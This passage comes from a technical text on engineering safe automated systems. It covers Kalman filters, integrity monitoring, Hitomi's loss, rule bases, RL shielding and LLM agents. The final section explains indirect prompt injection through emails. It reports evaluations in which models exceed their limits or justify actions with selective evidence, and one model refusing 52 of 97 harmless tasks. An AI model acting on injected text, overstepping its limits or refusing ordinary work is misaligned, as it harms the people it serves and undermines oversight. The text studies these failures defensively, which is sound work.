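Suppose engineers set q = 0.01 m² and r = 1 m². These settings describe a person who typically wanders 0.1 m per step and a detector with a typical error of 1 m. But the person walks steadily at 0.5 m per step.

After many steps the variance settles to a constant value. Putting the update into the next prediction gives P⁻ = P⁻r / (P⁻ + r) + q, or

(P⁻)² − qP⁻ − qr = 0

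The positive solution is P⁻ ≈ 0.105 m². The gain is then 0.105 / 1.105 ≈ 0.095. The variance after an update is also about 0.095 m², so the filter computes a standard deviation of 0.31 m.

The real error also settles to a constant value. Let e be the average distance between the person and the prediction. An update reduces it to (1 − K)e, and the person's next step adds 0.5 m, so in the steady state e = (1 − K)e + 0.5. This gives e = 0.5 / K ≈ 5.3 m before each update and about 4.8 m after it, which is 15 times the reported standard deviation. If the person is walking towards the vehicle, the planner will place them 4.8 m farther away than they are.

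Cantone and Chirkis ran a similar experiment, in which a filter with a stationary model tracked a moving vehicle through 20 noisy measurements. The estimate drifted smoothly away from the truth. This makes the fault hard to spot by eye, because a smooth track looks more trustworthy than the scattered measurements behind it.

The best correction is a better model. A filter that also estimates velocity does not keep lagging behind someone walking at a constant speed, but it will overshoot when they stop or turn. Carpenter and D'Souza likewise recommend that a filter estimate sensor biases and allow for forces missing from its model. They advise against treating a bias as a constant, because the estimate can become outdated.

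### Testing the innovations

Engineers can detect a wrong model without knowing the true position, because a correct model also predicts how large the innovations should be. They should average zero and have variance S = P⁻ + r. The normalised innovation squared is

ε = (z − x̂⁻)² / S

If the model is right, ε follows a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom, so it averages 1 and exceeds 6.63 in only 1% of cases. For the walking person, the lag alone contributes 5.26² / 1.105 ≈ 25, and measurement noise adds about 1. ε then exceeds 6.63 for more than 99% of the measurements, so this test would detect the fault almost at once.

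Detecting a smaller mismatch requires averaging ε over several measurements. With q = 0.1 m², the lag is 1.4 m and ε averages 3.3, so about six in seven measurements pass the test individually. But the average of 20 values from a correct filter exceeds 1.88 only 1% of the time, so an average near 3.3 is strong evidence of a mismatch.

The test can't detect an error that the measurements and the estimate share. With the slipped camera mount, the filter settles 2 m from the truth and the innovations still average zero. Delays can instead cause a filter to reject accurate measurements, according to *Kalman Filtering with Uncertain and Asynchronous Measurement Epochs*, and camera systems are especially prone to them because images take time to process. If the yard vehicle is moving at 5 m/s and treats an image that is 0.2 seconds old as current, everything ahead appears 1 m too far away. The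 innovation may then fail the test even though the detection was good.

### Larger noise terms and robust likelihoods

Engineers who doubt the motion model can raise q, which increases the gain. The figures below are for the same walking person, with r still at 1 m². The actual error is a root-mean-square value that includes both lag and noise.

| Process variance q (m²) | Gain | Lag after update (m) | Reported standard deviation (m) | Actual error (m) | Average ε |
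|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.10 | 4.8 | 0.31 | 4.8 | 26 |
| 0.1 | 0.27 | 1.4 | 0.52 | 1.4 | 3.3 |
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.3 | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.8 |

At q = 1 m² the reported uncertainty is about right, but the estimate is only slightly better than the raw detections, whose error is 1 m. Cantone and Chirkis raised q in their experiment until the estimate followed the measurements almost exactly, and then questioned why anyone would use a filter in that case.

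An adaptive filter adjusts the noise terms during operation. It averages recent squared innovations and, if the average is larger than their predicted variance S, raises the process noise q until the two agree. But raising the sensor noise r can produce the same agreement. To explain the walking person's innovations as sensor noise, r would have to be about 28 m². The gain would then fall to 0.019 and the lag would grow to 26 m, making the error more than five times worse. The order of the innovations helps distinguish the two causes, because sensor noise makes their sign change at random, whereas a lag keeps it the same from step to step.

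Robust likelihoods deal with occasional wild measurements. A Gaussian likelihood makes very large sensor errors practically impossible, so one false detection can drag the estimate a long way. A Student's t distribution allows for more of them. With four degrees of freedom, a measurement u standard deviations from the estimate gets the weight

w = 5 / (4 + u²)

An innovation of one standard deviation gets a weight of 1, and an innovation of ten standard deviations gets about 0.05. This weighting suits a detector that sometimes mistakes a post for a person. But a person who has moved also produces large innovations, and a robust filter with a stationary model will discount those too.

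### Integrity monitoring and protection levels

Aviation has a well-developed method for deciding when not to use a position estimate. Navipedia's *Integrity* (2011), an article in an online encyclopedia of satellite navigation, defines integrity as the trust that users can place in the information, including the system's ability to warn them in time. Four quantities make this precise:

- The alert limit is the largest position error that an operation can tolerate without an alert.
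- The time to alert is the longest permitted delay between the error becoming too large and the warning.
- The integrity risk is the probability that the error exceeds the alert limit.
- The protection level is a calculated bound on the error. The probability that the error exceeds it must be no greater than the target integrity risk.

Because a receiver in flight cannot measure its actual error, it compares the protection level with the alert limit. If the protection level is larger, the crew must not use the service for that operation. Accuracy figures in civil aviation usually cover 95% of errors, while Navipedia gives a range of 99.999% to 99.9999999% for integrity.

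The FAA's *Wide Area Augmentation System Performance Analysis Report* (2026) shows how far a safety bound can exceed the errors observed. The system uses ground stations to check GPS signals and broadcasts corrections to aircraft. At its test sites in the continental United States, from October to December 2025, 95% of vertical errors were below 0.8 m at the best site and 1.7 m at the worst. The vertical protection level, the system's bound on vertical error, stayed below 20 to 31 m 99% of the time, depending on the site. If errors were Gaussian with the spread of the worst site, only one in ten million would exceed 4.6 m. The protection levels are much larger because they must also cover satellite faults and atmospheric disturbances that may not occur in an ordinary three months.

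Such caution barely restricts aircraft. The standard service for landing approaches with vertical guidance allows a vertical protection level of up to 50 m, and it was available at least 99.65% of the time at all of those sites. But a yard vehicle that must know a person's position to within 2 m could not work with a bound 20 times its typical error.

Engineers also can't get a sound protection level just by multiplying the filter's standard deviation. For a risk of one in a billion, a Gaussian calculation gives the walking person a protection level of 6.1 × 0.31, or 1.9 m. With an alert limit of 2 m, the track would count as usable even though the actual error was 4.8 m. Navipedia calls this hazardously misleading information. Even when the model is roughly right, a filter's distribution has limited accuracy in the low-probability tails that integrity depends on, as *Reliable GNSS Localization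 Against Multiple Faults Using a Particle Filter Framework* (2021) points out.

Receiver autonomous integrity monitoring uses redundant measurements to check one another. In a version called solution separation, the receiver calculates its position from different groups of measurements and compares the results. Suppose three instruments measure a distance as 10.1, 9.9 and 14.0 m. The first two closely agree, and leaving out the 14.0 changes the average from 11.3 to 10.0 m, so the third instrument is probably faulty. The monitor must also calculate the largest error that its fault test might miss, called the protection level.

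Many of these methods assume that at most one measurement is faulty. If two of the three instruments had read about 14 m, the check would have rejected the correct one. *Visual Measurement Integrity Monitoring for UAV Localization* (2019) explains that the assumption is unsuitable for cameras because each visual feature supplies two or three measurements, so one misidentified feature produces several faulty measurements.

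Researchers have begun to adapt the method to ground vehicles and robots. *Data-Driven Protection Levels for Camera and 3D Map-based Safe Urban Localization* (2021) describes how to calculate bounds for a vehicle that locates itself by comparing camera images with a map. The bounds widen when several positions fit the image about equally well, as might happen between rows of identical trailers. But as of *Improving Visual Place Recognition Based Robot Navigation By Verifying Localization Estimates* (2024), visual navigation had received little integrity work compared with satellite navigation. Mobile networks are further along, as the standards body 3GPP adopted an integrity framework for cellular positioning in Release 18, according to *Vehicular Wireless Positioning* (2026).

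In that framework, the target integrity risk comes from an analysis of what could go wrong in the whole application. For the yard vehicle, the alert limit would likewise depend on how closely the planner may pass a person. If engineers replaced the Kalman filter, they would keep both values but have to recalculate the protection level.

### How rejecting measurements can lock in an error

Many filters also use the innovation test to discard measurements, which works well against isolated faults. In one of Cantone and Chirkis's experiments, a sensor reported 10 feet for a vehicle 1 foot away, the filter rejected the reading, and the estimate did not change. Carpenter and D'Souza consider such rejection essential in an extended Kalman filter, because its straight-line approximations become inaccurate when innovations are large.

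But rejecting a measurement is right only if the measurement is wrong and the model is right. Suppose the person in the earlier example stands still until the filter has settled, then starts walking at 0.5 m per step. The 1% limit accepts innovations up to √(6.63 × 1.105) ≈ 2.7 m, and the average innovation exceeds this after about eight steps. Even the largest accepted innovation moves the estimate by only 0.095 × 2.7 ≈ 0.26 m, about half the distance the person covers in one step. The filter therefore falls further behind and soon rejects every measurement.

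The filter does not recover on its own. Without updates, P grows by 0.01 m² per step, which slowly widens the rejection limit. After 100 rejections in a row, the limit is about 3.7 m, but the person is more than 50 m from the estimate. The distance grows in proportion to the number of steps, while the limit grows only with the square root of that number. Without rejection, the error would have stayed at 4.8 m.

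A stricter limit makes the problem worse. When Cantone and Chirkis rejected every measurement more than one standard deviation from the prediction, their filter accepted only four of ten ordinary ones.

A simple safeguard is to count consecutive rejections. If the model is right, three in a row at the 1% level happen about once in a million steps, or every six days with two measurements a second. A longer run is strong evidence that the filter is wrong. When a filter's variance has become too small but its estimate is still good, Carpenter and D'Souza advise resetting the variance and keeping the estimate. They also recommend letting operators force the filter to accept a type of measurement, and keeping a separate trajectory for comparison. For the lost pedestrian, a reset to a very large variance would bring the gain close to 1, and the next detection would put the estimate within about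 a metre of the person. The high gain also makes the filter vulnerable to a bad measurement or an interruption just after the reset.

### The loss of Hitomi

Hitomi, a Japanese X-ray astronomy satellite, broke apart on 26 March 2016, five weeks after launch. The Japan Aerospace Exploration Agency (JAXA) had spent ¥31 billion (about $286 million) on it, according to Scientific American's *Software Error Doomed Japanese Hitomi Spacecraft*. JAXA's *Hitomi Experience Report* (2016) reconstructs the accident from telemetry and simulations.

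Gyroscopes on board measured how fast the satellite was turning. They had a small bias, which would cause a growing error in the calculated direction. A star tracker measured the direction from the positions of stars. A Kalman filter combined the two measurements and estimated the bias, so the satellite could keep its direction for a while when the tracker had no view of the stars.

Shortly before 3:30 a.m. Japan time, Hitomi finished turning to a new target while the Earth blocked the tracker's view. The tracker found stars again at about 4:10 and the filter restarted. JAXA had chosen a high gain for restarts because it shortened the wait before observations could begin. The high gain also made the bias estimate jump briefly, but on earlier occasions fresh star data had soon brought the estimate down. Specialists had noticed the jump in design reviews. The conclusion of later discussions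 was that the filter needed no adjustment, although not every member of the review committee agreed.

This time the tracker lost the stars again almost immediately, probably because too few bright ones were in view for its default settings. The bias estimate stuck at 21.7 degrees per hour, when the real bias was about 0.3. The control software corrected the gyroscope readings by this amount and calculated that the satellite, which was motionless, was rotating. It tried to stop the rotation with the reaction wheels, heavy wheels whose spin turns the satellite the other way, and this set the satellite rotating at about 22 degrees per hour.

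The tracker recovered within minutes and measured the true direction. But JAXA had configured the software to ignore the tracker whenever it differed from the estimate by more than 1 degree, and at 22 degrees per hour, a gap that large opens in less than three minutes. The reasons for this rule were sensible in isolation, since the tracker sometimes produced noisy readings, the gyroscopes were normally accurate for a while without it, and ground staff could step in. The software was still rejecting correct star data almost six hours later.

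Hitomi had a sun sensor that did not depend on the filter. The sun should have been within 30 degrees of one of the satellite's axes, and by the last contact it was about 123 degrees away. But the sensor was accurate only over a 20-degree field, and the project team feared that using it would interrupt observations with unnecessary switches to safe mode. The fault detection software therefore calculated the sun's direction from the filter's estimate, so when that estimate was wrong, the check failed too. The designers had also considered an automatic alarm for long periods without star data, but they left this to ground staff, who did not receive clear enough instructions.

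Over the next hours, the wrong attitude estimate also kept magnetic devices from removing the momentum that was building up in the wheels. Soon after 10:06, by JAXA's estimate, the momentum passed its limit and the satellite switched to a safe mode that used thrusters. That mode was supposed to find the sun and hold the satellite in a slow, stable spin. But in late February an operator at a support company had prepared new thruster settings and, unaware that the software needed positive values, had left some of them negative. Nobody tested the settings in the simulator. The thrusters sped up the rotation until, at around 10:40, both solar panels and an extended boom broke off.

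The estimator contributed to the accident by producing the false bias and rejecting the data that could have corrected it. By themselves, these errors led to a slow turn and a gradual loss of solar power. One rotation took about 16 hours, whereas JAXA calculated that the panels would break at about 150 degrees per second, some 25,000 times faster. Failures in the system around the estimator caused the rest of the accident. According to JAXA's analysis, a sun sensor with a wider field of view could have triggered an earlier safe mode, which would have reset the bias and used the wheels instead of the thrusters.

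The sun sensor and the thruster safe mode both pass the swap test, since neither depends on how the satellite estimates its attitude. The safe mode destroyed Hitomi, although the sun sensor could have saved it. JAXA's instructions to its other satellite projects therefore cover both the estimator and the whole system. A satellite should not run for long on an estimate while its estimator is rejecting star data. It should use direct readings, such as sun-sensor output or generated power, to decide when to enter safe mode. Operators should simulate new control settings before sending them.

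## Rules, decision trees, optimisers and reinforcement learning

Hitomi's software correctly followed its rule for ignoring the star tracker, but the rule depended on the assumption that the estimate was more reliable than the tracker, which was false in this case. The yard vehicle's planner consists of rules, which are easier to read than network weights or noise settings. But readable rules can still have gaps, contradict each other or depend on a false assumption.

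### Rules and expert systems

A rule joins a condition to an action, such as "if a person is within 5 m, stop". An expert system applies many such rules, usually collected from specialists, to the facts of a case. Suppose the planner also has a rule never to stop on the railway siding that crosses the yard. If someone comes within 5 m while the vehicle is on the siding, the two rules conflict, and the result depends on which one the program checks first.

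Software can find such faults before anyone runs the system. *Completeness and Consistency in a Rule-Based System*, by Suwa, Scott and Shortliffe, describes a checker for ONCOCIN, an expert system that advised cancer doctors at Stanford in the early 1980s. The checker groups the rules that set the same parameter in the same context. For each group, it lists every combination of the rules' conditions and marks which rules apply to each.

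One group of rules set the dose of the drug cytoxan using three conditions: whether blood counts called for a lower dose, whether this was the first cycle of chemotherapy, and whether it was the first cycle after significant radiation. These yes-or-no conditions gave eight combinations. Two rules gave different doses for one combination, and two other combinations had no rule. One gap was for patients in their first cycle, with no recent radiation, whose blood counts called for a lower dose.

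An expert still has to review the results. Two other ONCOCIN rules gave different doses for the same patients, but one was a default that applied only when all ordinary rules had failed. Some apparent gaps are combinations that cannot occur, such as a pregnant man. The table also doubles in length with each added yes/no condition, so 20 conditions produce about a million rows.

In *Checking a Knowledge-Based System for Consistency and Completeness* (1987), Nguyen, Perkins and colleagues applied a similar program to many rule bases and added a chart of which rules depend on which. Later methods cover more kinds of fault. *Semantics and Analysis of DMN Decision Tables* (2016) deals with numeric ranges, where gaps are easy to overlook. For example, if one rule stops the vehicle below 5 m and another slows it above 5 m, neither applies at exactly 5 m. *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification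 and Validation* (2025) includes a check for circular rules, which need each other's conclusions before they can apply.

These checks compare rules only with one another, so they cannot detect a wrong premise. *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes* (Wright, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) describes nine cases from hospitals. One alert reminded staff to offer a drug to help smokers quit if they were not already taking one. Its list of such drugs included every product containing varenicline. In 2021 US regulators approved a varenicline nasal spray for dry eyes, and the software automatically added it to the list. The alert then stopped appearing for smokers who used the spray, although nobody had changed the rule. One of the researchers found the fault after seeing a Facebook advertisement for the spray.

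Changes in working practice can have the same effect. In April 2023, a Mayo Clinic alert about isolating infectious patients suddenly began to interrupt staff far more often. Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts*, report that technical reviewers found no logical error or software change. Interviews with staff pointed to several causes, including the end of universal masking around that time.

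Engineers therefore control for wrong premises through maintenance. They can watch for sudden changes in how often a rule applies, read users' complaints, and review the rules when the surroundings change. Wright and colleagues recommend an automatic notice whenever a known drug becomes available in a new form. The yard planner's most important premise is that its tracks include everyone nearby. If the network misses a person on a crossing, the planner will follow its rule to wait until the crossing is clear and still let the vehicle go.

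### Decision trees

A decision tree is usually learned from data. The training procedure repeatedly picks the question and threshold that best separate the examples, and each path through the questions ends in an output. Suppose engineers replace the planner's speed rules with a small tree trained on the choices of experienced drivers. Its inputs are the tracked distance d to the nearest person and the speed c at which that distance is shrinking. It has five paths:

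| Path | Conditions | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | d < 6 m, c > 0 | stop |
| 2 | d < 2 m, c ≤ 0 | stop |
| 3 | 2 m ≤ d < 6 m, c ≤ 0 | crawl |
| 4 | d ≥ 6 m, c > 1.5 m/s | crawl |
| 5 | d ≥ 6 m, c ≤ 1.5 m/s | full speed |

The property to verify is that the tree never selects full speed when d is below 5 m. Only path 5 leads to full speed, and it requires d to be at least 6 m, so the property holds for every possible input, including values absent from the training data. A stricter property, that the vehicle always stops when d is below 5 m, is false because path 3 makes the vehicle crawl at d = 4 m and c = 0.

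The proof concerns the tracked distance, which may be wrong. The badly tuned Kalman filter described above placed a walking person 4.8 m too far away. With that error, someone 4 m from the vehicle would appear to be 8.8 m away, and the tree could select full speed.

Trees often fail by learning a coincidence in their training data. If hardly anyone walked through the yard in heavy rain while the engineers were recording, training may produce a branch that selects full speed in rain. An engineer who reads the tree's paths can spot and remove this branch. ISO/IEC TR 5469 (Bureau of Indian Standards edition) states that engineers can sometimes analyse and verify learned parameters after training, and can then apply existing functional safety standards to the model.

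This advantage shrinks as trees grow. A tree with 20 successive tests can have about a million paths. A computer can still check a stated property on each path, but nobody will read them all to notice a strange branch that no property covers. Random forests, which combine the outputs of many trees, are harder to check even for a computer, because the result depends on one path from each tree. A hundred trees with eight paths each have 8¹⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, combinations of paths. Most are impossible because their paths contradict each other, but a tool has to search for the possible ones, much as it splits cases when checking a neural network.

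Clause 8.3 of TR 5469 mentions two ways to restore readability. One is to search for the most accurate tree of a limited size, called an optimal classification tree. The other, born-again tree ensembles, replaces a forest with a single tree that gives the same answers, though that tree may be large.

### Optimisers and planners

An optimiser scores its options by an objective. If its designers leave something out of both the objective and the constraints, the search will select a higher-scoring option however much that option harms what was left out.

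Suppose an optimiser chooses the yard vehicle's speed v along a 100 m row of docks, where people can step out from behind trailers just 5 m in front of the vehicle. If the only objective is to minimise the travel time, 100/v, the optimiser chooses the top speed. At 8 m/s, with a reaction time of 0.5 s and braking at 3 m/s², the vehicle needs 14.7 m to stop.

A hard constraint excludes such answers, however good their score:

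0.5v + v²/(2 × 3) ≤ 5

The fastest permitted speed is then 4.18 m/s, and the trip takes 24 seconds.

Engineers might instead add a penalty to the objective, such as 2 seconds for each metre by which the stopping distance exceeds 5 m. The best speed is then 4.86 m/s, and the vehicle stops after 6.4 m, which is too far. The penalty is too small because, at the 5 m limit, each extra metre of stopping distance saves about 3 seconds. A penalty of 4 seconds per metre would work here but fail on a 200 m row, where an extra metre saves 6 seconds. The time saved per extra metre at the limit is the constraint's Lagrange multiplier.

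With hard constraints, the best solution often lies exactly on the limit, which leaves no margin for error. A sensitivity check shows how much this matters by changing one assumption at a time. If wet ground reduces braking to 2 m/s², a vehicle at 4.18 m/s stops after 6.5 m. Designing for wet ground lowers the speed to 3.58 m/s and adds only 4 seconds to the trip, which seems worthwhile. Engineers also need to decide what the vehicle does when no option meets the constraints, such as when someone steps out 1 m ahead. It might brake fully or switch to a backup controller.

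In *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026), a simulated robot drove straight through hazard zones because its training rewarded it only for reaching goals. It reached 33 goals in one run. A robot whose training also limited contact with hazards went around most of them and still reached 31.

### Reinforcement learning

Both robots learned by reinforcement learning. At each step t, an agent observes a state s_t, takes an action a_t and receives a reward r. Training adjusts its policy π, the rule it uses to choose actions, to increase the expected total reward. A discount factor γ, slightly below 1, gives later rewards less weight.

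Reinforcement learning shares the optimiser's weakness, in that a misspecified reward leads to the wrong behaviour. TR 5469 gives the example of a camera system rewarded for detecting people, which can score highly by following the same people around while missing events elsewhere. One remedy is an independent system that checks whether the claimed rewards are genuine.

Reinforcement learning adds the problem of unsafe exploration, because an agent learns what an action does by trying it. Forbidding dangerous actions from the start prevents accidents but also leaves the agent without data about danger. ISO and IEC warn in particular against letting a program explore at random while it is still connected to a hazardous industrial process.

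#### Constrained policies

Designers can keep safety out of the reward and give it a separate cost c, such as 1 for each moment spent in a hazard zone. The agent then has to solve

maximise over π: E[ Σ_t γᵗ r(s_t, a_t) ]  subject to  E[ Σ_t γᵗ c(s_t, a_t) ] ≤ d

where d is the permitted cost. A common method subtracts the cost from the reward after multiplying it by λ, which plays the same part as the 3 seconds per metre in the dock example. Nobody has to guess λ, because training raises it while the measured cost C exceeds d and lowers it otherwise:

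λ ← max(0, λ + η(C − d))

Here η sets the size of each adjustment.

Tomilin and colleagues compared seven safe learning methods with PPO, a standard method that ignores costs. They used eight simulated tasks, each at three levels of difficulty, and trained each method ten times for 500 million steps. They counted a policy as safe if its average cost per run was below 25.

| Method | How it treats cost | Safe cases | Cases with the highest reward among safe methods |
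|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | ignores it | 3 | 2 |
| PPOCost | subtracts it from the reward at a fixed rate | 12 | 1 |
| PPOLag | adjusts λ as above | 23 | 2 |
| PPOPID | adjusts λ with a more responsive controller | 19 | 1 |
| PPOSauté | shows the agent its remaining cost budget | 6 | 1 |
| P3O | raises a penalty when the policy breaks the limit | 17 | 8 |
| FOCOPS | restricts how far each update can change the policy | 20 | 6 |
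| CRPO | alternates between raising reward and lowering cost | 14 | 3 |

The fixed penalty did much worse than the adjustable one, as the dock example would suggest. PPOLag was the most reliably safe method but rarely earned the most reward.

The rankings by reward change easily. On one task, changing a single general training setting raised the scores of three methods from between 25 and 34 to about 81, which put them above FOCOPS. The costs of PPOLag, PPOPID and FOCOPS stayed close to the limit under most settings. Few researchers have the resources to do ten training runs for a published comparison, and with only three, the uncertainty was about 40% of the average score.

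Even the best result here is weaker than a safety engineer would want. The limit applies to an average, so a policy with a cost of 200 in one run out of ten and zero in the others would pass. The agent also has to incur costs during training before it can learn to reduce them. These agents received distances and other measurements directly. When Tomilin and colleagues gave agents camera images instead, no method learned a useful policy on five of the eight tasks, even at the easiest level. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes tests of two newer methods on another benchmark. In two of its eight environments, neither method found a policy within the limit.

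#### Shielding

A shield blocks unsafe actions during training as well as in use. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) compute a shield from a logical specification of what must never happen and a simplified model of the surroundings. In their example, a program learns to heat a 100-litre water tank efficiently by opening and closing an inlet valve. Up to 1 litre per second flows out, and 1 to 2 litres per second flow in when the valve is open. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and each valve setting must last at least three seconds to limit wear.

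The computation treats this as a game in which an opponent controls the flows within those ranges. It finds every state from which the opponent could force a violation, and the shield forbids any action that might lead to one of those states. The shield keeps the valve from opening above 93 litres, because three seconds at 2 litres per second could add 6 litres and bring the level to 99, the highest safe level in the model. When the tank is nearly empty, the shield keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4 litres, because the tank could lose 3 litres if the valve closed for three seconds.

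The guarantee holds only while the system behaves as modelled. If someone installed a pump that delivered 3 litres per second, opening the valve at 93 litres could add 9 litres and flood the tank. Alshiekh and colleagues deliberately count behaviour outside the model as a win for the controller, so the shield is not required to keep the system safe after such behaviour occurs.

In many settings every useful action carries some risk, and a strict shield would block almost everything. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, instead calculate the risk of each action a in state s:

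risk(s, a) = Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) · V_min(s′)

P is the probability that the action leads to state s′, and V_min(s′) is the lowest achievable probability of a later violation from that state. The shield permits actions with a risk up to a threshold δ, or the least risky action if none qualifies. In one test, agents had to cross slippery tiles beside lava. With thresholds of 1% and 0.1%, shielded agents rarely fell in, and they earned high rewards early in training. An unshielded agent eventually earned a reasonable reward but fell in throughout training.

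However, a threshold on each action does not limit the total risk. If an agent takes 100 actions that each carry an independent 1% risk, the chance of at least one violation is 63%. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) proves that no shield can both guarantee a limit on total risk and leave every policy within that limit unchanged. Suppose chance sends an agent to room A or room B with equal probability, each room has one safe action and one fatal action, and the permitted risk is 50%. A policy that takes the fatal action only in room A has a 50% risk, which is permitted, but one that takes it in both rooms is certain to fail. Both policies act the same way in room A, so a shield cannot distinguish them there. To guarantee the limit, it has to block the fatal action in at least one room, which interferes with the permitted policy that takes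 the fatal action only in that room.

Heck and colleagues also built shields that do guarantee the limit by taking the agent's earlier choices into account, but permissive versions can need a large collection of histories. Pranger and Könighofer's tool, which builds simpler shields, lists every state individually, so it handles only small models. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) proposes computing shields for parts of the model separately and combining them.

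The hard part of shielding the yard vehicle would be modelling how people move. If the model allows for people stepping in any direction at any moment, the shield will keep the vehicle still whenever someone is near. If the model only covers people who keep to the walkways, the shield's guarantee no longer holds once someone leaves them.

Researchers developed this kind of shielding for reinforcement learning, but a shield that checks actions after the agent chooses them passes the swap test. It needs only the current state and the proposed action, so engineers could also put it behind a rule-based planner. A shield that gives the agent a list of permitted actions beforehand works only with a learning method that accepts such a list.

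### The techniques compared

The last column gives, for each technique, a control that relies on something the others lack.

| Technique | Where its behaviour comes from | How failure shows itself | Control with no counterpart elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | weights learned from examples | a wrong answer, often with high confidence | detecting unfamiliar input from activations |
| Bayesian estimator | an explicit model and noise settings | a smooth estimate that drifts away while its stated uncertainty stays small | comparing innovations with their predicted variance |
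| Rules | conditions and actions written by people | no applicable rule, two that conflict, or correct reasoning from a false premise | listing all combinations of conditions to find gaps and conflicts |
| Decision tree | questions and thresholds learned from examples | a strange branch, or a sudden change of output at a threshold | proving a property by reading every path |
| Optimiser | an objective and constraints | a high-scoring solution that sacrifices whatever the designers left out | hard constraints that every accepted solution must meet |
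| Reinforcement learning | rewards received during trial and error | high reward for unwanted behaviour, or accidents during training | restricting which actions the agent may try while it learns |

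## Large language models and the software around them

A large language model is a neural network, so it shares the weaknesses of the yard vehicle's person detector, such as confident errors on unfamiliar input. Developers train it on text. It computes a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word, given all the tokens before it. The probability of a whole text is the product of these:

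p(w₁, …, w_n) = Π_t p(w_t | w₁, …, w_{t−1})

A program writes an answer by picking a token from this distribution, adding it to the text and running the network again. If other software treats some of the output as commands, the combined system can act as an agent, and the functions it can call are known as its tools.

Suppose the freight yard's office uses such an agent to read emails from haulage companies, book loading docks and send drivers the gate code.

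### What sets language models apart

The vehicle's detector has one use in one yard, so its engineers can list what might go wrong there. The model behind the office agent also drafts contracts and writes software for customers its developer doesn't know. Functional safety starts from a specific hazardous event, and the developer can't list those events without knowing how the model will be used.

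A large language model receives instructions and data in the same text. The office agent's model, for example, receives the office's standing instructions, the clerk's request and the haulier's email as one sequence of tokens, so a sentence in the email can have the effect of an instruction. If an outsider plants such a sentence, the attack is called indirect prompt injection. A Kalman filter avoids this problem because it takes its measurements and noise settings as separate variables, so no measurement can change a setting.

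It is often hard to specify what counts as correct output from a language model. A tester can compare the detector's boxes with a labelled image, but there is no single right reply to an angry haulier. Some requirements are still easy to state, such as never sending the gate code to an address outside the customer list. These tend to be about actions, which software can check, rather than the quality of the text.

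The model may also be nearly the whole system. The vehicle divides its work among four parts, but in the office agent one network interprets the request, makes the plan and reports the result. The agent therefore has no separate planner to inspect, and it has nothing like the laser scanner unless engineers add it.

### Controls in the model

Safety training changes the weights after the model has learned from ordinary text. In a common method, people compare pairs of answers to the same request, and developers fit a second network, the reward model, to their choices. It gives each answer a score r such that

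P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r_B − r_A))

If A scores 2 points more than B, people should prefer it 88% of the time. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model's policy π to

maximise E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where x is the request, y the answer and π₀ the model before this stage. The KL term measures how far the new model has moved from the old one. Without it, training might find strange answers that score highly for reasons nobody intended, as optimisers tend to do.

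Developers can also write down principles and have a model judge which of two answers follows them better, so that people don't have to compare every pair. A principle such as "do not report work as finished when it is not" applies to both booking docks and writing software. But the principle only influences the model's weights, and no program looks it up at run time the way the yard planner looks up its rules.

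Changes in training have had large effects on recent models. OpenAI's launch page for GPT-6 Astra (2026) describes a test of whether a model keeps within its limits when a task is difficult or impossible. Without the safeguards used in production, the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol exceeded its limits in 48% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in none. OpenAI's safety overview for GPT-6 Astra (2026) reports a smaller difference in a simulation of more than 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks, where Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for the more serious kinds of misbehaviour. OpenAI had changed many things between the two models, from the initial training data to the grading in reinforcement learning, so these figures don't measure the effect of any single method.

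Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) comes closer to isolating one. Some of the company's training tasks are impossible for a legitimate reason, and the model earns a reward only if it accepts failure without trying to get around the obstacle. Researchers continued training a half-trained version of Claude Mythos 5 with more of these tasks. They measured biased reasoning, meaning selective use of evidence to justify an action, on a scale from 1 (best) to 10. The half-trained version averaged about 5.2, the released model 4.1, and the version with the extra tasks 2.8. Another model assigned the scores, but people who reviewed individual transcripts found them reasonable.

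Anthropic had earlier chosen between two versions of Mythos 5, one trained on early tasks of this kind and one trained without them. Employees found the version without them much more usable, and its alignment scores were only slightly worse, within the usual variation between training runs. Anthropic released that version and now regards leaving the tasks out as a mistake. It had suspected that the tasks made the model lazy, but later experiments gave little support for this. The versions also differed in a penalty for asking unnecessary questions, which may explain part of the employees' preference.

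Caution can also make a model refuse harmless work. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 refused 52 of 97 ordinary office, banking and travel tasks with no attack present. The researchers suspect that the model associated the setting with attacks because it comes from a well-known prompt injection benchmark. If so, the refusal rate in real offices would be lower.

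### Measures around the model

The simplest measure is to limit the agent's permissions. If the office agent has no tool for deleting records, it can't delete any, whatever text its model produces. Isolation goes further by removing the network connections the agent could use to reach other computers. Both measures pass the swap test.

Engineers can also require a person to confirm certain actions, such as sending the gate code to a new address. Confirmation works best for rare actions, because a clerk who has to approve 200 bookings a day will soon approve them without reading them.

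Classifiers are separate models that check the text entering or leaving the main model and can block it. Their main drawback is false alarms. Suppose one request in 10,000 is harmful, and a classifier blocks 95% of the harmful requests and 1% of the harmless ones. Out of a million requests, it blocks 95 harmful ones and about 10,000 harmless ones, so fewer than one in a hundred blocked requests is harmful. A classifier can usually stay in place when the main model changes, although one that is itself a language model may make the same mistakes as the main model.

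Products can combine these measures. In the auto mode of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a classifier checks each proposed action before it runs, unless a rule already allows it. If the classifier denies an action, the agent receives the reason and can try something else. After three denials in a row, the software prompts the user.

### Separating instructions from data

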